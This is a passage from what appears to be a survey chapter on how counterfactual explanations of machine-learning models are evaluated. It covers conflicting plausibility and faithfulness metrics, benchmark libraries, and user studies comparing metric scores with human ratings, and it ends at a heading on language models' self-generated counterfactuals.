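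## Whether the metrics agree, and why no standard has formed

In the experiments on counterfactual training, two plausibility scores disagreed on two of the nine datasets. Kareem and colleagues tested how common such disagreement is. They ran five generators on nine image classifiers, six for handwritten digits (MNIST) and three for small photographs (CIFAR-10). They targeted every possible class with each generator, then applied several plausibility metrics to the same counterfactuals.

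### Little agreement on images

Two of the generators come from Alibi, a well-known software toolkit. Of these, alibi-CF roughly follows Wachter and colleagues' method, while alibi-Proto-CF is Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which steers the search towards a typical member of the target class and penalises images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. The other three search within the compressed code of a generative network. Min-Edit looks for an image that the classifier assigns to the target class, C-Min-Edit adds a penalty for distance, and PIECE also takes account of features in the original image that would be unusual in the target class. These are their average scores on digits:

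| Generator | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | Structural similarity to the target class (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alibi-Proto-CF | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| alibi-CF | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The generator alibi-Proto-CF produced the most plausible digits according to IM1, but by far the least plausible according to the other three metrics. On photographs, it again had the best IM1 score and the worst IM2 score. Van Looveren and Klaise proposed both IM1 and IM2 in the paper that introduced alibi-Proto-CF, so even two metrics from the same paper can give opposite results.

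Average IM1 scores need some caution, because IM1 is a ratio and a few images with a tiny denominator can dominate the average. For the three generators that use a generative network, the standard deviation was about 10, roughly three times the average. Kareem and colleagues also compared the metrics by rank, which limits the influence of extreme values:

| Metrics compared | Perfect agreement would give | Digits (22,877 counterfactuals) | Photographs (12,353 counterfactuals) |
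|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and structural similarity | −1 | 0.014 | −0.066 |
| Moran's I and structural similarity | +1 | 0.262 | 0.17 |

On digits, the correlation between IM1 and structural similarity has the wrong sign. Its p-value is 0.037, but with almost 23,000 images, even a correlation too small to matter can be statistically significant. The correlation for Moran's I is stronger, at 0.262, but it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in ranks. Kareem and colleagues think even this agreement may be limited to alibi-Proto-CF, which scores badly on both metrics.

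Structural similarity was close to zero for every generator on photographs, so that result is weaker evidence of a conflict between the metrics than it looks. On digits, structural similarity did separate the generators, so the lack of agreement there is stronger evidence.

Kareem and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of plausibility. They may be right, since IM1 compares two classes while Moran's I measures smoothness, and an image can do well on one and badly on the other. But the correlation would also be low if one of the metrics barely measured plausibility. The generator with the best IM1 score had an example image with a checkerboard in one corner, which is hard to reconcile with IM1 measuring plausibility.

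### Partial agreement on tabular data

Metrics for tabular data also disagree, although they can agree about extreme cases. *CONFEX* reports a local outlier factor (LOF) and the average distance to the nearest 10 per cent of the target class. Its LOF score is +1 for a counterfactual that counts as ordinary and −1 for an outlier, so an average of 0.47 means that about 74 per cent counted as ordinary. The table shows results for a neural network trained on California Housing.

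| Generator | Counted as ordinary by LOF | Distance to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CONFEX-Tree, main settings | 86% | 0.16 |
| CONFEX-Tree, stricter confidence requirement | 37% | 0.16 |
| Wachter | 74% | 0.20 |
| ECCCo | 20% | 0.20 |
| Greedy (a version of Schut) | 1% | 0.82 |

Greedy ranks last on both distance and LOF. Wachter and ECCCo tie on distance, but nearly four times as many of Wachter's counterfactuals pass the LOF test as ECCCo's. The two versions of CONFEX-Tree, the paper's own generator, also tie on distance but differ just as sharply on LOF.

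*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* compares its own generator, PSCE, with two others, BayesCF and Schut, on five datasets and two kinds of model. It uses IM1 and the average-distance implausibility score. In nine of the ten comparisons, PSCE is best on both, which looks like strong agreement. But the two metrics agree on whether BayesCF or Schut is better in only three of the ten. In the remaining comparison, on breast-cancer data, they put all three generators in exactly opposite orders:

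| Generator | IM1 (lower is better) | Implausibility (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PSCE | 1.55 | 5.76 |
| BayesCF | 1.20 | 7.20 |
| Schut | 1.12 | 7.41 |

These results are less discouraging than those for images. If one generator is much better or worse than the rest, different metrics will often show it. They are much less reliable for choosing between generators of similar quality, which is the usual purpose of a benchmark.

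### Six measures of plausibility

Papers rarely report the same metric in the first place. These six, all from 2025 or 2026, measure plausibility in six ways:

| Source | What the score measures | What it compares the counterfactual with | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fair Recourse for All* | Squared reconstruction error of an autoencoder | The training data | Lower |
| *CONFEX* | LOF, converted to +1 or −1 | The target class | Higher |
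| *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* | Average distance to the nearest records | Training data from any class | Lower |
| Furman and colleagues | Log density under a normalizing flow | Records the model assigns to the target class | Higher |
| *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* | Average distance, under the name "implausibility" | The target class | Lower |
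| Kareem and colleagues | Average structural similarity, also under the name "implausibility" | The target class | Higher |

Two of the papers use the name "implausibility" for a score, but a higher score means less plausible in one and more plausible in the other, so readers who compare them can easily misread the results. The choice of comparison group matters more, because when a score uses all the training data, a record can score well by looking like a typical defaulter's.

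### A student's attempt at a standard

In a 2024 bachelor's thesis at Delft, Yücel proposed metrics for plausibility and faithfulness because neither had a standard one. The abstract presents them as a "correct and reliable means" of measuring both, but the experiments support a much narrower conclusion.

One proposal was to measure plausibility with the local outlier factor (LOF). On the thesis poster, Yücel describes training ten models for each combination of dataset and model type, then generating counterfactuals for the same five inputs from each dataset. LOF broadly followed the same trend as Altmeyer and colleagues' implausibility score. Replacing Euclidean distance with Gower distance, which can handle both numbers and categories, made too little difference to be worthwhile.

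The comparison uses very few inputs, only five per dataset. It also tests LOF against a score that can rank the empty centre of a class above every real member, so agreement between the two is not clear evidence that LOF is right. The poster also states that counterfactuals become less plausible as LOF approaches 1, although on the usual scale a value near 1 marks an ordinary record.

Yücel's other proposal was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single feature by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

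D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of the two samples that fall at or below t. If D is small, the counterfactuals and the real members of the class have similar distributions. Yücel found no software package for the version that handles several features at once, so this proposal has little empirical support.

Running the test on one feature at a time would not solve the problem. If a lender shuffled ages and years of employment separately among its repayers, both features would keep the same distributions and D would be 0 for each, even though some 22-year-olds would have 15 years of employment. The test is also of little use for judging a single counterfactual. With only one value in the sample, D is the larger of the shares of real members above and below it. D is then never less than 0.5 and is smallest at the median, so values near the median would score best.

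Yücel acknowledges that time constraints limited the analysis of reliability. A larger study could repair that, but several deeper obstacles would remain.

### The true distribution is unknown

When LOF and distance disagree about a lender's counterfactuals, the lender cannot check which is right, because the true distribution of repayers is unknown. This makes it hard to choose between plausibility metrics, but it cannot fully explain why no standard exists. Image generation researchers have the same problem, yet they adopted the Fréchet Inception Distance as a common metric despite its flaws.

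The best way to check the metrics is to test them on artificial data whose distribution is known. According to DFKI's catalogue, Mahajan and colleagues used known distributions in synthetic experiments to score counterfactuals, and the same approach can test the metrics themselves.

Suppose a tester simulates repayers whose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60 and who have all worked since they were 18. A 22-year-old must have exactly four years of employment. The distance between two records is the difference in age plus the difference in years of employment.

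| Record | Possible? | Average distance to repayers | Distance to the nearest repayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, 22 years employed | Yes | 20.0 | 0 |
| Aged 22, 4 years employed | Yes | 36.2 | 0 |
| Aged 22, 15 years employed | No | 29.3 | 11 |

Average distance ranks the impossible 22-year-old as more plausible than the real one. She also scores better than nearly a third of the simulated repayers, because her 15 years of employment bring her closer to the middle of the group. Distance to the nearest repayer ranks the three records correctly.

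This test shows that average distance is unreliable for detecting impossible records. Nearest-neighbour distance passes the test but fails in 100 dimensions, so passing doesn't show that a metric is reliable. A metric can pass any number of simulations and still fail on real borrowers, whose ages and work histories are related in ways the tester didn't think to include.

Real data also allow a partial check. A lender can set aside the records of some borrowers who repaid, make corrupted copies, and see whether a metric scores the originals better. Schut and colleagues dropped IM2 after a test of this kind. The result depends on the type of corruption, since a metric may detect one kind of error and miss another.

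### A model's reasoning has no answer key

Faithfulness poses a different problem, since researchers can inspect the model but have no list of correct explanations to check a metric against. Kareem and colleagues call this lack of ground truth the main challenge in measuring the faithfulness of counterfactuals. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, likewise finds too few benchmark datasets annotated with the explanation a good method should give.

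One response is to test whether explanations recover a known rule. Stefanowski describes experiments in which Guidotti did this. As the number of features grew, rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rule. Methods that score feature importance missed some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. These results are a reason not to rely on fidelity, because an explanation can match a model's predictions well and still misstate the rule.

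Those experiments did not concern counterfactuals, but the approach carries over if the tester builds the known rule into the model, not just the data. Kareem and colleagues mention synthetic datasets as a possible source of ground truth, but a network trained on such a dataset may not learn the rule that generated it. Suppose that, in the simulated data, borrowers repay if they earn at least £50,000, and that everyone who earns that much lives in a favoured postcode and nobody else does. A network could ignore income, rely entirely on postcode and still predict perfectly. A tester who assumed it had learned the income rule would mark a faithful explanation as wrong.

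It is safer to test a metric on a model whose rule we have written ourselves. The lender's points system, for example, uses only income and postcode, so a faithfulness metric should give a worse score to a counterfactual that needlessly changes the phone company. Completeness, the score based on SHAP, fails this test because an extra change can never lower it.

A planted rule can therefore show that a metric misses a particular kind of error, but not that the metric works on a large trained network, where several features may carry the same information and there may be no short rule. Knowing the rule also does not settle what faithfulness means. The lender's rule is completely known, yet the income counterfactual is faithful under some definitions and unfaithful under others, so the tester has to choose a definition before marking any answer as correct.

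### Generators optimise the scores that grade them

Stefanowski observes that developers design generators to satisfy particular measures, often by building those measures into the search, and then show that the new method beats older ones on selected metrics. He has firsthand experience of this practice as a co-author of the paper on PPCEF. He compares the state of research on explanations to what the statistician David Hand called an "illusion of progress" in classification.

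PSCE's search includes a term that raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the counterfactual under a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. This may be why it usually wins on both IM1 and average distance. A generator can also benefit from a metric that isn't in its search, if its developers use that metric to choose its settings. *CONFEX* states that it reports CONFEX-Tree at the bandwidth with the best plausibility. The bandwidth controls how local the method's uncertainty estimates are. On California Housing, that choice gave an average LOF score of 0.72, against 0.47 for Wachter. At four of the nine bandwidths the appendix lists for the same confidence level, CONFEX-Tree would have scored below Wachter.

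This practice is defensible if the metric measures plausibility accurately, because a generator that optimises it will then produce plausible counterfactuals. But if the metric is wrong, the search will exploit the error. For example, if the data formed a ring, a generator that minimised average distance to the data would move towards the empty centre.

Using several metrics makes it harder to choose among counterfactuals. Stefanowski describes a method that collects counterfactuals from several generators and discards any that another candidate dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. If there are too many to show a user, the method picks one by comparing them with an ideal point that combines the best value on each criterion.

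This avoids naming one metric as the standard, but it does not protect against a bad metric. Nothing can dominate a candidate that has the best score on even one criterion, so the empty centre would stay on the front as long as average distance was one of the criteria. It is safer to judge generators by a metric that none of them optimised and that has already passed tests with known answers.

### Each kind of data needs its own distance

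Most plausibility metrics need a distance, and no single distance suits every kind of data. The choice has a significant effect on results, according to DFKI's catalogue, which lists weighted feature-by-feature, Jaccard, cosine, Mahalanobis and Gower distances, among others. Images need a measure such as structural similarity. For time series, tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.evaluator.metrics.distribution* imports a distance based on dynamic time warping, which aligns two series by stretching and compressing them before comparing them.

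Even a distance designed for mixed data involves awkward choices. Gower distance divides a numerical difference by the feature's range, counts a difference in category as 1, and averages over the features. If incomes range from £20,000 to £120,000 and postcode is the only other feature, a £15,000 raise has a Gower distance of

(15,000/100,000 + 0) / 2 = 0.075

while a move to a favoured postcode has a distance of 0.5. Now add one borrower who earns £1.02 million. The range of incomes grows to £1 million and the distance for the raise falls to 0.0075, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

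One option is to derive the distance from the data. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) does this by treating a counterfactual and its factual as a pair drawn jointly from the underlying data distribution. The approach applies to many kinds of data and leaves less to the researcher's taste. But the distribution is unknown, so errors in estimating it become errors in the distance.

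Researchers could set a standard by agreeing on one distance for each type of data, together with rules for scaling and outliers. The variety of data explains why there is no universal metric, but not why papers on ordinary tabular data still use so many different metrics.

### Software and test procedures differ

Results from two papers may not be comparable even when both use the same metric. Kareem and colleagues had this problem within a single study. Some of their generators were written for the software framework Keras and others for PyTorch, so they usually had to train each network twice, once in each framework. The paired networks' accuracies were mostly within about one percentage point, but the gap reached 5.3 points on photographs, so the generators were not always explaining the same model. For one digit classifier, they instead converted a single set of weights to both formats,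 and alibi-CF then failed on almost every image. They also suspect that bugs in the original code caused some of the incorrect counterfactuals.

The choice of target class had an even larger effect. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57 per cent of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in 9 per cent. Across all target classes, it succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts, but it reached at least one target class for 79 per cent of the images. A paper could report any of these figures as the generator's success rate. The average plausibility scores cover only counterfactuals that reached the target, so PIECE's good scores on digits come from about a quarter of its attempts.

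Shared libraries have standardised only part of the evaluation. CARLA, which Pawelczyk and colleagues released in 2021, put many generators, datasets and evaluation measures into one Python package. Furman and colleagues credit it with making comparisons much easier, but note that researchers can still vary the preprocessing, the models and the constraints on features. RobustX, a 2025 library, standardises a narrower task, testing whether counterfactuals survive changes to the data or the model.

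CEL, Furman and colleagues' own library, standardises much more. It tests every generator on the same data splits and classifiers, under the same constraints. It also scales every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, which matters because density depends on units. Scaling the features from 0 to 10 instead would lower the log density by about 2.3 per feature, or about 53 for a dataset with 23 continuous features. Within CEL, the choice of scale can't favour one generator over another because it is the same for all of them.

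A shared procedure removes accidental differences, but someone still has to choose the metric. CEL's benchmark measures plausibility by log density, and PPCEF and C-CHVAE score well on it. The paper also concludes that SACE, which adapts real past cases, stays closest to the data, a property it elsewhere links to a low LOF. Researchers who want the most plausible counterfactuals could therefore choose different generators based on the same benchmark. The choice of log density also favours PPCEF, which optimises it and which some of the CEL researchers developed.

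For datasets with more than two classes, CEL tests only one selected pair of classes, a limitation that looks important given Kareem and colleagues' results. It makes no difference when there are only two classes, such as approving or refusing a loan, but it could matter a good deal for CEL's digit dataset, which has ten. A later version could add the other pairs fairly easily.

CEL's benchmark also omits faithfulness, which is a larger omission. It measures validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, so a generator can do well on all four without showing what the model relies on. Its developers designed the library so that others can add metrics, but a faithfulness score would first need a definition that researchers accept and some evidence that the score measures faithfulness as defined.

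## Whether the metrics match human judgement

Developers often claim that people will find their counterfactuals plausible, but they support the claim with a computed score instead of a user study. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that researchers had tested only 21 per cent of them on users. The body of the paper gives the number of tested methods as 25, which is 25 per cent of the methods but 21 per cent of the 117 papers surveyed. Only seven papers included a user study comparing methods.

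Newer counts cover research on explanations in general. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers, of which 253 used phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found a human study in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total. The search missed any paper that tested people without using such a phrase, so the true share is probably higher. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the share with a human study at 11 per cent of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88 per cent of a small sample of checks.

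Keane and colleagues also note that the usual evidence for plausibility is circular, because developers score a generator on the property they built into it. They knew of no study showing which distance measure best matches people's sense of how different two records are. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms by any of the usual measures, but 2.312 rooms makes no sense to a buyer.

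### Seven metrics and 167 raters

Liedeker and colleagues compared computed metrics with human ratings of the same counterfactuals. They used Van Looveren and Klaise's method to explain XGBoost models trained on the mushroom, obesity and heart-disease datasets, then selected 85 valid counterfactuals with a wide spread of metric scores. They analysed answers from 167 participants recruited online. Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

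The raters saw a table showing the original record beside the counterfactual, with the changes highlighted and a short description. They rated on a four-point scale whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into a quality score.

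They computed seven metrics for each counterfactual:

- sparsity and proximity
- closeness, the average distance to the five nearest training records
- diversity, how unrelated the changed features are to one another
- the oracle score, the trust score and completeness

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined score, at r = 0.31. That accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

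These overall figures hide large differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Diversity correlates negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, so the two correlations partly cancel when the datasets are combined. Some of the individual results may be due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings (including the combined score) and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if no metric were related to the ratings.

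The direction of the correlations is also uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues report a rating scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no") and don't mention reversing it. On that scale, understandability was the best rated of the five qualities, with the lowest average, 1.87. Yet they treat higher numbers as better when they conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms. If they did not reverse the scale, people preferred larger changes, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. In either case, the correlations are equally weak, and the correlation for diversity has opposite signs in the two datasets.

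Papers usually report several metrics together, so Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether a combination could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model and measured the results by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of always guessing the average rating)

on counterfactuals that the model had not seen. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have worked better. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. In the more favourable case that the paper shows in detail, predicting satisfaction for heart disease, the best combination reached 0.33 with three metrics, and adding more made the predictions worse. Even 0.33 is probably too optimistic, because it is the highest of 127 results from only 25 counterfactuals.

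### How far these results go

The small samples make the failed predictions less surprising. With 25 counterfactuals and five-fold cross-validation, each model learned from 20 examples, which is very few for a model with seven inputs. The study could have missed a useful combination of metrics.

The individual correlations have a similar limit. Within one dataset, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Liedeker and colleagues consider this adequate because a metric that could replace human raters should show a large correlation. That is a fair argument against using any of the seven metrics as a replacement, but some of them may still correlate moderately with human ratings. Even with all 85 counterfactuals, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3.

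Individual raters agreed little with one another, and their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. This limits how strongly any metric can correlate with the ratings. If the reliability of the averages were 0.5, for example, a metric that matched people's underlying opinions perfectly would correlate with the measured ratings at only about 0.7.

All the counterfactuals came from one generator, so they may have been too similar in quality to test the metrics fairly. The combined scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. A metric might distinguish an adversarial image from a realistic one and still fail to rank 30 reasonable changes to a mushroom. The raters were members of the public, and Liedeker and colleagues did not test the raters' knowledge of mushrooms or heart disease. Doctors might have rated the heart-disease counterfactuals differently.

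### Learning from the closest counterfactual

Experiments can measure what people learn from an explanation as well as how they rate it. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured learning with a game in which players feed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. Players had to discover for themselves that more leaves of plant 2 helped, but only in combination with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

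After every second round, the game showed players what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, the smallest change that would have helped, while the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to be an example from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected players to learn more from the plausible counterfactuals, because these would give a better picture of the data.

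The opposite happened. The closest group had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. Of 100 players, 74 passed the attention and effort checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Kuhl and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small and say larger studies need to confirm it.

They suggest that a small change may seem more plausible to a beginner, who doesn't know what aliens normally eat and so can judge a suggestion only by its similarity to the last meal. A larger change may also be harder to understand. Both explanations fit the result, but the experiment didn't test either.

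The game had no impossible records, so it is a poor test of whether people benefit when a generator avoids them. The full dataset contained every combination of plants, and the researchers trained the model on a sample of it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The closest counterfactuals were therefore meals a player could serve, even if they were missing from the sample. The result supports small changes over larger ones when both are possible, but it does not suggest that people learn more from impossible records, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of employment.

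In the survey after the game, the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful or usable they found their explanations. Anyone relying only on these ratings would have concluded that the two kinds of counterfactual were equally good.

### Counterfactuals that people draw

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals instead of rating them. They showed 42 students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 that it had labelled as a 3. The students edited each image to help the network label it correctly. In a pilot, five students did the same for 30 simple drawings of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

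The researchers ran four generators on the same images: Wachter and colleagues' method, Van Looveren and Klaise's method, REVISE, and CEM, which makes sparse changes and uses an autoencoder to keep them realistic. On the digits, the students changed the images much more than any generator except REVISE. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. These students made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than the generators that search for small changes. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the generators altered a few pixels or found no counterfactual.

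These human-made images give another way to check the metrics, since a good plausibility metric should score a digit that a person has corrected above one with a few stray pixels. These are the results for digits:

| Source of the counterfactual | IM1 (lower is better) | Local outlier factor, rescaled (higher is better) | Network's confidence in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
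| CEM | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Wachter | 1.01 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| REVISE | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

IM1 ranks the human images first, but its scores are so close together that it barely distinguishes a redrawn digit from an almost unchanged one. The local outlier factor scores REVISE's images much better than the human ones. Only the network's confidence, averaged over many runs with parts of the network switched off at random, clearly favours the human images, but this measures how sure the classifier is rather than whether the image is realistic.

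The researchers computed these scores by averaging all the participants' edits to each image and scoring the result. Averaging can make an image score as more typical on some metrics and blurrier on others, so the scores may not represent any one person's drawing.

The task also differs from the usual one, because the students knew that the image was really a 5 and had to make it a better 5, whereas a rejected borrower needs to move from one class to another. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a prototype, but the students drew counterfactuals and never chose between finished ones. People may draw a complete digit because that is the obvious way to correct a bad one, but they may still learn more about the network from a smaller change.

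### Predicting ratings from other ratings

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Domnich, Välja and colleagues introduced CounterEval, a dataset of human ratings for 30 counterfactual scenarios. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education learns that she would earn an above-average salary if she had a bachelor's degree. The researchers based the scenarios on real generators' output but altered some so that the set included clearly good and clearly bad examples. They recruited 206 people, excluded ten for unreliable answers, and had each person rate every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities.

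A follow-up by the same group, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), used the seven qualities to predict satisfaction. A linear model reached an R² of 0.76, and about 0.72 on scenarios not used to fit it. The best predictors were feasibility (whether the suggested actions are realistic) and trust (whether the rater believes they would bring about the result). This trust rating is unrelated to the trust score. Without these two predictors, R² fell to 0.58.

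All the inputs here were ratings from the same person who gave the satisfaction score, at the same sitting. Someone who dislikes an explanation will probably rate it low on everything. The study shows how people's opinions relate to each other, but it does not test whether an algorithm could compute feasibility or trust without asking them. The contrast with the negative values that Liedeker and colleagues obtained therefore does not establish that satisfaction is predictable if we measure the right things.

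In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) found that judgements of feasibility vary from person to person. They first asked 20 online workers to choose between pairs of changes that would get a loan approved. The workers picked the closer counterfactual 64 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. They used the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature, and weighted the distance by those estimates. In the second interview, participants chose the counterfactual that was closer by their own weights 80 per cent of the time. Most also had limits on what they would consider. One ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

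In both parts of the study, the researchers chose pairs on which different distances disagreed, so the percentages do not apply to counterfactuals in general. Even so, the results make it doubtful that one fixed distance could match everyone's preferences.

### Language models as substitute raters

User studies are slow and expensive, so Domnich and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict people's ratings. They sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high, and used models to predict the category. Without further training, the best model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. After fine-tuning on part of the data, the best accuracy rose to 85 per cent. But that test reused scenarios from the training data with different questions, so a model trained on a scenario's low fairness rating could use it to predict a low satisfaction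 rating.

On six entirely new scenarios, the best fine-tuned model was right 81 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 88 per cent on satisfaction, but only 67 per cent on feasibility and 50 per cent on trust, the two qualities that best predict satisfaction. With so few scenarios, one or two unusual cases could have changed these figures a good deal. The models were GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3, which are now old, and newer models may well do better.

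A language model that imitated human raters perfectly would solve the problem of cost, but Domnich and colleagues warn that developers could tune their explanations to get high ratings from it. Its ratings would also provide no more information than human ratings do.

### What a weak correlation counts against

A weak correlation with human ratings is direct evidence against using a metric as a substitute for asking people what they find believable. Liedeker and colleagues' results are enough to reject all seven of their metrics as general replacements for raters, at least for members of the public judging this kind of data.

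Many plausibility metrics are instead meant to measure whether a record fits the process that produced the data, which people can misjudge. Few people know, for example, whether any mushroom has both a green cap and a fishy smell, so a metric based on thousands of real mushrooms may be right when its score conflicts with their judgement. People can also misjudge a borrower whose combination of debts looks ordinary but almost never occurs among people who repay.

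Human judgement is better evidence when people know the subject well. Anyone can see that a 22-year-old cannot have worked for 15 years, or that a digit has a checkerboard in one corner. A metric that scores such examples well has failed as a measure of coherence with the data, and comparing its scores with human judgement exposes the failure. So the human-drawn digits are stronger evidence against the local outlier factor than the mushroom ratings are against closeness, even allowing for the averaged images.

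As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human judgement cannot test faithfulness. The people in Liedeker and colleagues' study saw two records and a list of changes, but never the model. Completeness is meant to measure agreement with the model's important features, so its near-zero overall correlation with the ratings is no reason to reject it. People who did not know that the model also used postcode would probably rate the lender's statement about earning £50,000 highly for feasibility and clarity. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) similarly argues that users' satisfaction with explanations in general depends more on their own beliefs than on how precisely an explanation captures the network's behaviour.

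### Can an explanation be good if nobody can use it?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. On this view, if people find counterfactuals useless, both the explanations and the metric that scored them highly have failed, even if the metric measures coherence with the data or agreement with the model.

This is a strong argument against developing more elaborate scores without testing any of them on people. A rejected applicant gains nothing from a counterfactual she cannot follow, however accurately it reflects the model. But usefulness depends on the user. An image that looks like noise to the public may show an engineer where a classifier is fragile. Moshkovitz and colleagues also do not propose replacing faithfulness with users' approval, because they say that an explanation presented as representing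 a model must, in most cases, be faithful to it.

People's opinions are also an unreliable guide to whether they can use an explanation. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw simulated car crashes caused by an AI driver, with explanations of what the driver could have done differently. They found these counterfactuals more useful than explanations that did not suggest actions, and reported more confidence, but they were no better at diagnosing and correcting the failures. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues of a simulated app that advised diabetics about insulin. Counterfactuals did not make people better at predicting the right treatment, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

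The usability argument is therefore a better reason to test what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the model's other decisions, than to survey whether they like it.

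## Counterfactuals about language models

A language model's input is text, so its counterfactuals are edited texts. A plausible edit has to read like something a person would write and describe something that could exist. Unlike a credit model, a language model can also write its own counterfactual. Researchers can then give it the edited text and see whether its answer changes, which is a more direct test of faithfulness than they have for other models.

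### Perplexity and what it misses

Researchers commonly score the realism of an edited text by its perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of T words is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower values mean more predictable text. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The probabilities often come from a different model than the one being explained. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and reports the perplexity as "plausibility". *iFlip* (2026) also uses GPT-2 but calls the result "fluency", which is closer to what perplexity measures.

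Dull text scores well on perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared several passages and found the lowest perplexity in one that repeated itself and one with very simple vocabulary. A well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) found that biographies rebuilt by a machine, without any edits, had lower perplexity than the real biographies. Average distance has a similar fault, since it can rank a point in the empty centre of a class above the real members.

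Perplexity also depends on the length of the text. Suppose an edit replaces a word of probability 1/20 with one of probability 1/20,000, and every other word stays at 1/20. In a ten-word sentence the perplexity doubles to 40, but in a hundred-word text it rises only to 21.4. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) lists length, punctuation and repetition among the known problems with perplexity. To penalise repetition, it proposes a score that divides the squared share of distinct two-word sequences by the logarithm of the perplexity.

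A more serious problem for counterfactuals is that perplexity ignores the target class and largely ignores the facts. "The applicant is 22 and has been in work for 15 years" is fluent but implausible. A good language model may assign "15" a lower probability than "five", but one unlikely number hardly affects the average over a page. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) concludes that perplexity "measures fluency rather than meaning" and should only support other measures.

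In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compressed language models by storing their parameters less precisely. Compressing one small model to four bits improved the perplexity of its counterfactuals from 94 to 65 on one dataset but worsened it from 75 to 95 on another. The 48 people in their user study generally found explanations from the uncompressed models more coherent.

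### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

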